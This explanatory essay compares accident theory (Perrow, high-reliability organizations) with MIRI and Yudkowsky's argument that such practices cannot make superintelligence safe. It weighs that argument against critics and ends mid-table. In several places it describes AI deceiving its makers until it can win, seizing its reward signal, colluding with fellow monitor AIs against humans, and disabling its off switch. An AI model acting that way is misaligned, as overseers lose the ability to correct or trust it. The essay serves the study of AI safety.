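# MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why Ordinary Organizational Reliability Cannot Make Superintelligence Safe

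## Two theories of accidents in organizations, and MIRI's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that the practices that keep airlines, nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers dependable would not make a superintelligent AI safe. They think a developer could have excellent staff training, backups, incident reports and reviews and still lose control of the AI. Their reasons are that an intelligent system can find failures nobody imagined, that the first failure at a dangerous level of capability may leave nobody able to correct it, and that careful organizations succeed only at tasks they already understand.

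Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught researcher, co-founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, its staff worked on the theory of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is able to do otherwise. A system that behaves well only because it is weak does not count as aligned. More recently, the institute has turned to public warning and policy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is a fair summary of their view.

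MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) sets out the institute's position at greater length. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, including science and strategy. If researchers build it with anything like present understanding and methods, MIRI writes, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that people would not survive the result. But it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

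To support its claim, MIRI cites a widely signed but much weaker statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed it, has at different times put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years at 10% and the threat at more than 50%.

None of this yet explains why good organization could not make up for poor understanding. Sociologists have argued for forty years about whether careful people can run a hazardous technology indefinitely without a disaster, which is an older form of the same question.

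### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He reasoned that anything in a system can fail, from the design and equipment to the operators and the weather, so engineers add alarms, buffers and backups. These usually work. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or training course anticipated, and together they get past the safeguards and confuse the operators.

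Two properties make a system prone to this. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can surface in the second. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A system has tight coupling when one failure leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene, because the process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, and nobody can improvise a substitute part. Perrow plotted systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes, and some of the entries are shown below.

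| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A university is full of unforeseen interactions, but it has enough slack that somebody can replace an absent teacher or postpone a bad decision. A dam has no such slack, but when it breaks, everyone understands what broke. A system that combines unforeseen interactions with a lack of slack will eventually have what Perrow called a normal accident, one that the system's structure makes unavoidable however careful its operators are. "Normal" refers to the accident's origin in that structure, and such accidents may still be very rare.

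The theory draws on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early on March 28, 1979, a problem in the equipment that purified the plant's feedwater stopped the pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves shut after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose until a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor. A light on the control panel, recently added because the valve had caused problems before, went out, wrongly indicating that the valve had closed.

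So the operators did not know they were losing coolant. Emergency pumps had correctly begun forcing in fresh water at high pressure. But pockets of steam in the reactor were pushing water up into the one tank whose level the operators could read, and they had been trained to take a high level there as a sign of too much water in the system. They cut back the injection, and the core overheated. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived in the control room guessed what was wrong, and the crew closed a second valve to stop the leak, but it was too late to save much of the fuel. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, over half the core melted, and without the newcomer all of it might have, with large releases of radiation.

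According to the same entry, four things had failed. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. Investigators blamed the operators for cutting back the water, even though the company had trained them to do that. Perrow found this typical. Blaming the operators implies that the company needs better operators and can leave the plant as it is.

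The misleading light also shows why Perrow distrusted added precautions. Every new alarm or backup is another part that can fail and affect the rest of the system, and people will act on its readings even when they are wrong. He therefore thought that typical safeguards may create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow wanted the most dangerous technologies abandoned, scaled down, or redesigned to be simpler, with less tightly connected parts.

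The theory explains less than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* classes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes. It also concedes that almost all the systems that started out both complex and tightly coupled, including air traffic control, have since become simpler or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants may do the same. However, a clean safety record can owe a good deal to luck. After Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in American plants over twenty years that had the same catastrophic potential, but each time the wind, the crowds or some other condition for disaster was missing.

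Perrow also doubted that an organization could centralize and decentralize control at once, a problem his critics took up. Tight coupling requires central command, because there is no time to argue and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires leaving decisions to the people nearest the machinery, since only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults.

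### The organizations that did not fail

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that run a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. The organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and came to call such organizations high-reliability organizations, or HROs.

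The carriers were the most extreme case. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report what they saw aboard the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* as the ships trained off California and crossed the Pacific. They took Perrow's theory seriously and counted Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, though he did not. Since specialists classified the same disasters differently, the categories must be hard to apply even in hindsight. The researchers were puzzled that a ship with live bombs on deck, a crew largely new to the job and almost complete turnover every forty months or so worked at all.

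For each landing, carrier crews must set the four engines of the arresting gear, the cables that catch the aircraft, to the aircraft's weight. If the settings are too high, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if they are too low, the aircraft rolls off the end of the deck. The settings went over a radio net, where two stations repeated them and as many as a dozen people might be listening. By the time the *Enterprise* took its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, its crews had made about a million individual settings, and no recorded error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Across the fleet, experienced crew members recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million. The estimate relies on memory, and nobody documented the errors that someone caught in time.

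They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma. The ship had a steep hierarchy on paper, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt operations if they saw something wrong. Nobody punished false alarms. The units argued out the next day's plan among themselves, and superiors settled it by order only when the units reached an impasse. Everyone was constantly teaching or learning a job. When the Navy cut one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

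Weick supplied much of the theory. In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), he argued, with examples from air traffic control and NASA, that people's ways of thinking must become as complex as the systems they run, and that stories about past errors help by teaching people how the system can go wrong. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five principles in *Managing the Unexpected*. "Preoccupation with failure" means treating any lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere. Reluctance to simplify means looking for evidence against the comfortable explanation. Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening minute by minute. Commitment to resilience means having spare skills and the ability to contain an error before it grows. Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most make the decisions in a crisis,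 whatever their rank.

The scholars were interested in how these organizations became reliable largely without making mistakes and correcting them, so the theory may be relevant even to a technology that allows no mistakes. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, reproduces six criteria by which Rochlin defined an HRO. One, which Rochlin took from La Porte and Paula Consolini's article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), is that the organization is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". Weick also recalled that when the project began, organization theory took trial-and-error learning for granted, but these groups could not risk it. They learned instead from near misses, other people's accidents, drills and simulation. The crew of a carrier coming out of refit, for example, spent weeks handling single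 aircraft before gradually working up to a crowded deck.

HROs still learned partly by trial and error. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies both theories to AI, includes "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning" among the traits that Weick ascribed to HROs. Carrier crews did plenty of it. They worked out how to park aircraft on each new ship by trying, and when jets replaced propeller aircraft after the Second World War, the Navy could practise the new routines only at sea. Rochlin and colleagues call the written rules "the book of historical errors". They predicted that, barring remarkable luck, men would die while the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out a large carrier with no tradition behind it, learned to operate it. The reluctance to learn by trial and error therefore applied to errors that could destroy the ship or the organization. Crews learned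 a great deal from smaller errors and from decades of accumulated experience. Roberts says that all three organizations took many years to reach the performance her group observed.

She acknowledges that the research has weaknesses. Most studies look for what apparently reliable organizations have in common, which cannot show that organizations that fail lack the same habits. The field has never agreed on a definition. The original team also studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, without tracing how the larger organizations around them helped or hurt.

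The political scientist Scott Sagan put the two theories to a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. The military had every reason to be careful, along with money, discipline and constant drills, so high-reliability theory should have done well there. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned that alarm into an order to launch, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan applied each theory to his cases and found high-reliability theory wanting. Training was often ineffective, units frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew harmful lessons, and safety lost out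 to group interests and pressure to perform. That summary comes from Perrow's side of the dispute, and defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that no weapon ever went off by accident. But Sagan's near misses make it hard to credit good organization alone for that record.

The dispute has since reached AI companies. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare these companies with the organizations behind Three Mile Island, *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that a developer can comply fully with its own safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. Their argument concerns institutions that drift. MIRI's claim also covers a developer that avoids such drift and has the habits of a good carrier crew. Such a developer would have what this report calls ordinary organizational reliability, the usual means of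 safe operation: training, redundancy, reporting of near misses, and review and correction after failures. The term includes drills and simulation as well as lessons from actual accidents, but excludes Perrow's remedy, which was to redesign the technology or give it up.

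## Ordinary paranoia and security mindset: why more precautions may not add up

Training, backups and incident reports mostly protect a developer against failures that someone has already imagined or seen. Yudkowsky explained why he thinks this falls short in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from November 2017. In it, Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, questions Coral, a computer security professional. Amber doesn't see why security needs its own methods, since programmers already have to deal with unexpected behavior to stop their systems from crashing.

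Coral answers with arithmetic. Suppose a program takes one-kilobyte inputs. Each is about 8,000 bits long, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10^2,300. If a billion inputs arrive each second, and the dangerous ones are no more likely than the others, the first misbehavior will take about 10^2,291 seconds to appear. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, so neither ordinary use nor random testing would ever find the fault.

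An attacker can work backward from the result they want to an input that produces it, instead of sampling inputs at random. Someone who understands the code may notice that the programmer forgot to check the length of an input. They can then send a string so long that it spills into neighboring memory and overwrites the address the program will jump to next. Finding such an input may take them a day.

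Amber takes this to mean that the programmer has to outwit a smarter opponent. Coral says that is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Some process is systematically selecting for particular outcomes, which pushes the system into states it would never reach by chance. (If the program has no dangerous inputs, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.) So the argument also applies to an AI with no ill will, provided it searches hard enough for ways to get results. It also limits what a good safety record can prove. Carrier crews set the arresting gear about a million times without losing an aircraft to a recorded error, but nobody was searching for a setting that would cause a loss. Yudkowsky made up the figure of 10^100, though, and the calculation cannot show how many dangerous inputs a real system has or how hard they are to find.

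### The password file

The term "security mindset" comes from Bruce Schneier, who wrote a well-known cryptography textbook. He uses it to mean thinking about how things can be made to fail. He once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he gave it.

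Yudkowsky splits this way of thinking into two skills, a division he describes as his own. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks or failures and blocking each one. The harder skill is finding the assumptions that safety depends on and removing them.

His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that a thief will read the password file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk and then encrypt it. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key is on the computer too. Amber suggests hiding the key somewhere else, so the thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places.

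If each theft had a one-in-ten chance and the thefts were independent, seven keys would cut the thief's chance to one in ten million. But the thefts aren't independent. A thief who already has two hidden keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which will work on the other five. Suppose the chance is 10% for the first key, 50% for the second given the first, and 95% for each later key given the ones before it. Multiplying these, the thief gets two keys 5% of the time and all seven about 3.9% of the time. The five extra keys lower the risk only slightly, and they need extra code. If each one brought a 0.5% chance of a new bug that exposed the whole disk, the overall risk would rise to about 6%, compared with 5% for two keys.

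In *AI safety mindset* (2017), Yudkowsky gives the example of Germany's Enigma cipher machine, which changed each letter by passing it through three rotating wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels for a second round of changes. As a side effect, no letter could ever stand for itself, which greatly helped the people who broke the cipher. Perrow distrusted added safeguards because they can interact by accident, but codebreakers deliberately look for such interactions.

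Coral's solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the computer will accept. The designer also mixes a different random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it. This prevents the thief from testing one guess against all users at once, which matters if some have chosen weak passwords.

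The designer still hides the file in case the hash function turns out to be broken. Yudkowsky accepts such backups if they don't make the system harder to understand, but he wants one main defense that ought to hold by itself. Coral describes an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them in sequence, sure that nobody could break all twenty. She says an intern at the National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

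### Safety stories

Hashing the passwords removes a step from what Yudkowsky calls the safety story, the chain of reasoning and factual assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe. Coral suggests writing this story down using only neutral facts, without words such as "enough" or "fails" that depend on what the designer wants. So she replaces "nobody can guess the password" with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which leaves a guesser about 10^15 equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

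The second claim needs separate support, and Coral gives three reasons: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. One guess per second on each connection for a month comes to about 8 x 10^11 guesses. If every assumption holds, the chance of finding a given password is below 0.1%.

The limit of one guess a second applies only to guesses made through the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can guess on their own machine, and at a billion guesses a second would try every possibility in 13 days. The claim about entropy is also doubtful. A commenter on the dialogue's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, pointed out that a server cannot tell how a user came up with a password. A random generator could in principle produce "password123", so nobody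 can simply measure entropy in the way Coral recommends. This gap in Yudkowsky's model safety story is a little awkward for him, though it supports his view that people overlook their own assumptions.

He cares about such gaps even when they look harmless. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Avoiding that assumption would have been safer than trying to work out who might do this and why. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that can crash it as a security hole, because a crash proves that they were wrong about how the code behaves. This is close to what Weick and Sutcliffe called preoccupation with failure, so good organizations already have some of the habits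 Yudkowsky wants.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. Somebody once told him that an AI was unlikely to improve very fast overnight while nobody was watching. He replied, more or less, that developers should not have to guess the speed. They should build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, until a programmer has checked it. Likewise, an AI that discovers a new capability should wait for an operator to approve its use. Relying on an operator to watch and press a stop button assumes that the operator is present, attentive and fast enough to prevent a disaster. More generally, developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded. If an AI is looking for a way to harm them, their safety depends on having blocked every route it might find.

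France made a similar bet on speed before the Second World War, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It spent heavily on the forts of the Maginot Line but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its planners calculated that an invader would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give French troops time to move into position. In May 1940 the German army came through the forest before the French could stop it. The French command had ignored war games suggesting that this might happen.

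The approval rule itself assumes that the AI will recognize a new capability as new, that the operator will understand what they are approving, and that the AI cannot act without the operator. Yudkowsky grants that the rule protects people only if the system works as intended. A larger difficulty is that nobody has found the equivalent of a password hash for an AI's goals. His own attempt at a safety story is that training can reach only a certain region of possible neural networks, and that no network in that region would work out how to kill the programmers. He admits that even this is not a neutral fact. The dialogue therefore sets a standard but doesn't give AI developers a way to meet it.

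### Adding security later

In the sequel, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million for drones that will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, intends to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do that. Amber wants Coral to give him some tips.

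Coral thinks tips would be almost worthless, because improving very poor odds barely raises the probability of success. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to zero. The same fivefold improvement would lift a project with a 15% chance to about 47%. Probability follows the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^-x), where p is the probability of success and x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Raising x from -7 to -6 moves the probability from 0.09% to 0.25%, while raising it from 0 to 1 moves it from 50% to 73%. Good practice is therefore much more likely to change the outcome of a project that already has a fair chance.

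Coral's conclusion depends almost entirely on where a project lies on the curve, which the formula cannot determine. One commenter asked whether she could make a million predictions like this one and be wrong only once. Small gains at the bottom of the curve may also be worth having. Going from 0.09% to 0.25% nearly triples the chance of success, and if eight billion lives depended on it, the expected gain would be about 12 million lives. Coral's advice to give up on such a project makes sense only if the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

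Her case against adding security late is stronger, and follows from the kilobyte example. Ordinary testing catches bugs that turn up often enough to bother users, but it misses bugs that appear only when somebody searches for them, and the company ships those. To get rid of them, the team must robustly build everything an attacker can reach and everything those parts interact with. This limits what the product can do. Coral says OpenBSD cannot do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular operating system, does, because OpenBSD's developers could not review that much code. She expects caution to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, so a careless competitor with the same tools will finish first.

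Appointing an adviser wouldn't help much either, since Mr. Topaz would haggle over every inconvenient measure. Coral thinks the security expert on a project this new needs at least the standing of a cofounder. By the same reasoning, a safety team can't do much if it reviews an AI model only after other people have designed and trained it.

Commenters gave some good counterexamples. One wrote that PayPal succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, which its founders had not expected to face. Another described a medical equipment company that put a loyal manager in charge of security and sent him to courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could tell which consultants were good. The hardest case for Coral is Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in isolated compartments. If the isolation holds, its developers need near-perfection only in the small part that keeps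 the compartments separate, so Coral is wrong that they must build everything robustly. But a commenter who admired Qubes replied that its designers had made security a main goal from the start, and had accepted worse graphics and less convenience before writing any code. They had also followed Yudkowsky's advice to reduce the number of parts they had to trust.

### Can organizations learn it, and do they need it?

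Some readers doubted that there were two mindsets. One, who had just taken a university course in computer security, thought they lay on a continuum. This reader noted that the exam scores had a single peak, whereas an ability people either have or lack might have produced two. Coral herself allows that the boundary is fuzzy. A defender of the dialogue conceded in the comments that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that people often cannot learn the deeper skill.

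The argument about dependent failures holds even if security mindset is a matter of degree, because seven hidden keys are a bad idea however their designer thought of them. But if people can learn to look for hidden assumptions, a well-run developer can teach its staff to do so, making the skill part of ordinary organizational reliability. Yudkowsky's pessimism about organizations therefore depends on his least supported claim, that the skill is rare.

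Another commenter, who had worked for a firm that advised banks on fraud, questioned whether anyone needs such strict standards. Banks lose a tolerable amount to fraud each year. A hundredfold increase would put them out of business, but they think that unlikely and don't buy the elaborate protection that security experts recommend. If the experts were right, the commenter wrote, the financial system should be about to collapse. *What can we learn from insecure domains?* makes the same argument about cryptocurrency, home computers full of malware, and nuclear weapons, which all look hopelessly insecure but, its author writes, "basically work fine".

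The replies to that essay mostly offer specific explanations. Banks can reverse fraudulent payments, people stick to routes that others have found safe, and a first mistake is seldom fatal. The author was not satisfied, since nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment or a nuclear war, and suspected that people have a general knack for working in dangerous domains. But the author wondered whether the knack would still work against malware from something far more intelligent than any human. We can't tell from the examples, because the attackers in all of them were people.

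Yudkowsky had already accepted some of this. Coral says it is often reasonable to fix bugs as they appear if the software can't destroy anything important. She would worry less about the drones if each carried little cash and the company could repay every customer after a bad day. So the bank example counts against applying her standards everywhere, but it does not apply to a system whose failure nobody could undo.

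### Is an AI in training like an attacker?

A more basic objection, which Quintin Pope makes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), is that training an AI is nothing like defending a computer. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it, and soon it blocks almost none. But an alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, does not adapt to defeat the people using it. Users do attack chatbots with clever prompts, but Pope saw no sign that ChatGPT was trying to get around its own rules. He agrees that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and concludes that researchers should avoid creating one.

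Yudkowsky would mostly agree. He wrote in *AI safety mindset* that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but called that "a large 'if'". His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which acts to maximize a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would train it by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. A thorough search for reward is enough to lead AIXI to do this, even without hostility.

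Pope doubts that real training produces anything of the kind. He argues that language models predict text without wanting to predict it, just as water flows to the lowest level without digging out a lakebed to get lower. So the two disagree about whether training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal. Pope's evidence came from the chatbots of early 2023, which mostly answered questions. An agent that works for hours on a task has to look for ways around obstacles, which can include safeguards, so the comparison with an attacker fits better now than it did then.

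His figure of 99% also leaves a large risk if developers use the technique on many AIs. If they used it on a hundred separate AIs, and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was misaligned.

A commenter complained in *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* that real security researchers get credit for a flaw only when they can demonstrate it, and that people worried about AI had demonstrated few flaws outside toy systems. The standard is fair, but the complaint was based on the evidence of the time, and it gets weaker whenever a developer catches a deployed system misbehaving. The standard also works poorly for a flaw that only a superintelligence could exploit, since nobody can demonstrate it beforehand.

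Many people who work on AI safety have accepted that they will not find a single defense as good as the password hash. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant insight will solve the problem. He favors defense in depth, or the "Swiss cheese" approach, in which every layer has holes but the layers together let little through. Coral would ask whether the holes line up. Dung and Mai took up that question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail. They note that if all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

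Layers can fail together without any attacker. *Irretrievability* describes how NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the lander's aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

Yudkowsky expects layered precautions to do worse if the layers are themselves superintelligent. Some people propose having several superintelligent AIs watch one another, so that the rest will stop any that goes rogue. He replies that if nobody knows how to align any of them, they could negotiate an arrangement that suits them all better than protecting humans. The AIs would then fail together by agreement, so adding more would not help. Nobody can test this on superintelligences, but developers who use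 today's AIs to monitor one another can at least check how often the monitors miss the same things.

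## The first critical try: why learning from mistakes may run out

In most industries, engineers study a failure and do better next time. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers will lose this option just when they most need it. He set out the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), which he called a poorly organized list of "individual rants" about why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. Its central idea is the first critical try, the first time an AI operates at a level of capability where misalignment could kill or permanently disempower humanity. He spreads the argument over several points, but it goes roughly like this:

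1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.
2. Developers therefore have to train and test their methods where a misaligned AI cannot do this.
3. Those methods must keep working when the AI is more capable and the danger is real.
4. Some problems appear only at that stage, so developers cannot observe them in weaker systems.
5. Capabilities may rise quickly, and then several problems could arrive at once.

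If all of this is true, developers must solve some problems before they have seen them.

The third premise concerns distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. In this case, the AI becomes more capable and gains options it never had before. An AI with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well until it can win, so it first faces a real choice about rebelling once rebellion would work. Developers can stage a simplified version of that choice and train the AI not to rebel, but Yudkowsky expects this training to fail in a much smarter system. The operators will also have formed habits in safe conditions, and those habits may fail in dangerous ones.

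Yudkowsky relies on human evolution to support the last premise. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, and for tens of thousands of years human behavior more or less matched what selection favored. Then people developed a lot of technology in a short time, including contraception, and their behavior no longer matched. This is only one example, but Yudkowsky gives it a lot of weight because he knows of no other case in which an optimization process produced general intelligence.

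Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks researchers could work out which ideas succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries. He doesn't ask for perfection, and would accept an AI that did some enormous protective task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He is pessimistic because he thinks developers will have too few tries and too little time. He expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

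### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer tests an AI 3,000 times and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

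But this works only if future cases come from the same distribution as the tests. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether to trust them with a billion. If the borrower repaid ten dollars 3,000 times, the lender would have a good estimate of how often they steal ten dollars, but not of whether they would steal a billion, because the borrower can see which loan is worth stealing.

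Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, made a similar point in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Rocket engineers can put a dummy of the right weight in a capsule and expect the rocket to fly as it would with an astronaut on board, because the rocket's behavior doesn't depend on whether the flight is a test. If an AI can tell a test from real use, its behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

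People therefore disagree about how much comfort to take from today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, argued over the same evidence in Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Good behavior now is surely better news than bad behavior would be, but it comes from AIs that probably could not have taken over if they had tried.

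Tests can also miss a problem that nobody is hiding. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of leaded gasoline. The gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm to people.

### Viking 1 and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky restated his argument in *Irretrievability* on May 4, 2026, because he thought people in AI safety kept misunderstanding the phrase "one try". Much of the essay consists of historical cases, and he uses two of them to answer common replies to his argument.

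One reply is that developers can keep some way of correcting an AI after they release it, such as retraining it or shutting it down. NASA had taken this precaution with Viking 1. After the 1982 update left the antenna pointing the wrong way, engineers tried to work out where it was pointing, but never regained contact. The radio link let them fix many faults from Earth, but not a fault in the link itself. Yudkowsky compares a way of correcting an AI to an airplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight.

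An AI might be worse in this respect, since a misaligned one could have a reason to disable the off switch. But Viking 1 had by then worked on Mars for six years and done the job NASA built it for, even though nobody could visit it.

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to answer the objection that developers will build many AIs and so get many tries. He imagines a French official in 1929 who rejects the idea that France has only one chance. The official says that there will be many clashes with German soldiers, and that France can survive the loss of any one of its own. He adds that the army has the experience of the last war and will learn more as the invasion proceeds. Much of this is true, but France still had only one war to get right. Its generals' experience even made things worse, by giving them confidence in forts that would have won the First World War. German units came through the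 Ardennes one after another, but too fast for France to learn from the first and rebuild its defenses before the rest arrived.

So a project can allow many small mistakes and still be impossible to repeat. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to think otherwise. However, the example does not show how likely an early failure is to be final. Britain lost the same campaign but kept fighting, because the Channel gave it time to recover. Whether AI developers will have anything that gives them such time is a separate question.

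*AGI Ruin* says that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that researchers must derive a perfect theory of alignment without doing experiments, but he writes, "I have never said anything like this." He denies only that developers are on course to learn enough. NASA, for example, had learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer.

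### How much can weaker systems teach?

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to *AGI Ruin* the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but complained that Yudkowsky often slides from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot, since they already had toy models of alignment failures and standards for understanding AIs' internal workings that they could not yet meet. He also saw no need for methods to survive one enormous jump in capability, because developers train AIs continuously as they become more capable and each step may be fairly small. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want.

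Christiano also responded to Yudkowsky's guess that about half the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after AIs began deceiving their makers. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems, and if they don't, the later problems hardly matter because everyone dies anyway. This is a good answer to the worry about a long list of unseen problems, but it requires researchers to know that they have solved deception, and a skillfully deceptive AI would look much like an honest one.

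He conceded that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it before it is too late. He thought this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has little effect on the scientific one. A company could therefore learn from every failure its customers notice and still neglect alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one try need not be alarming. A sip of bottled water is a critical try because the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost never does. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did when they landed on the moon after practicing in similar enough but less dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that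 AI developers cannot do the same.

Carlsmith also asked whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AIs have if they could kill or disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI without help from others | Keep the world strong relative to every single AI |
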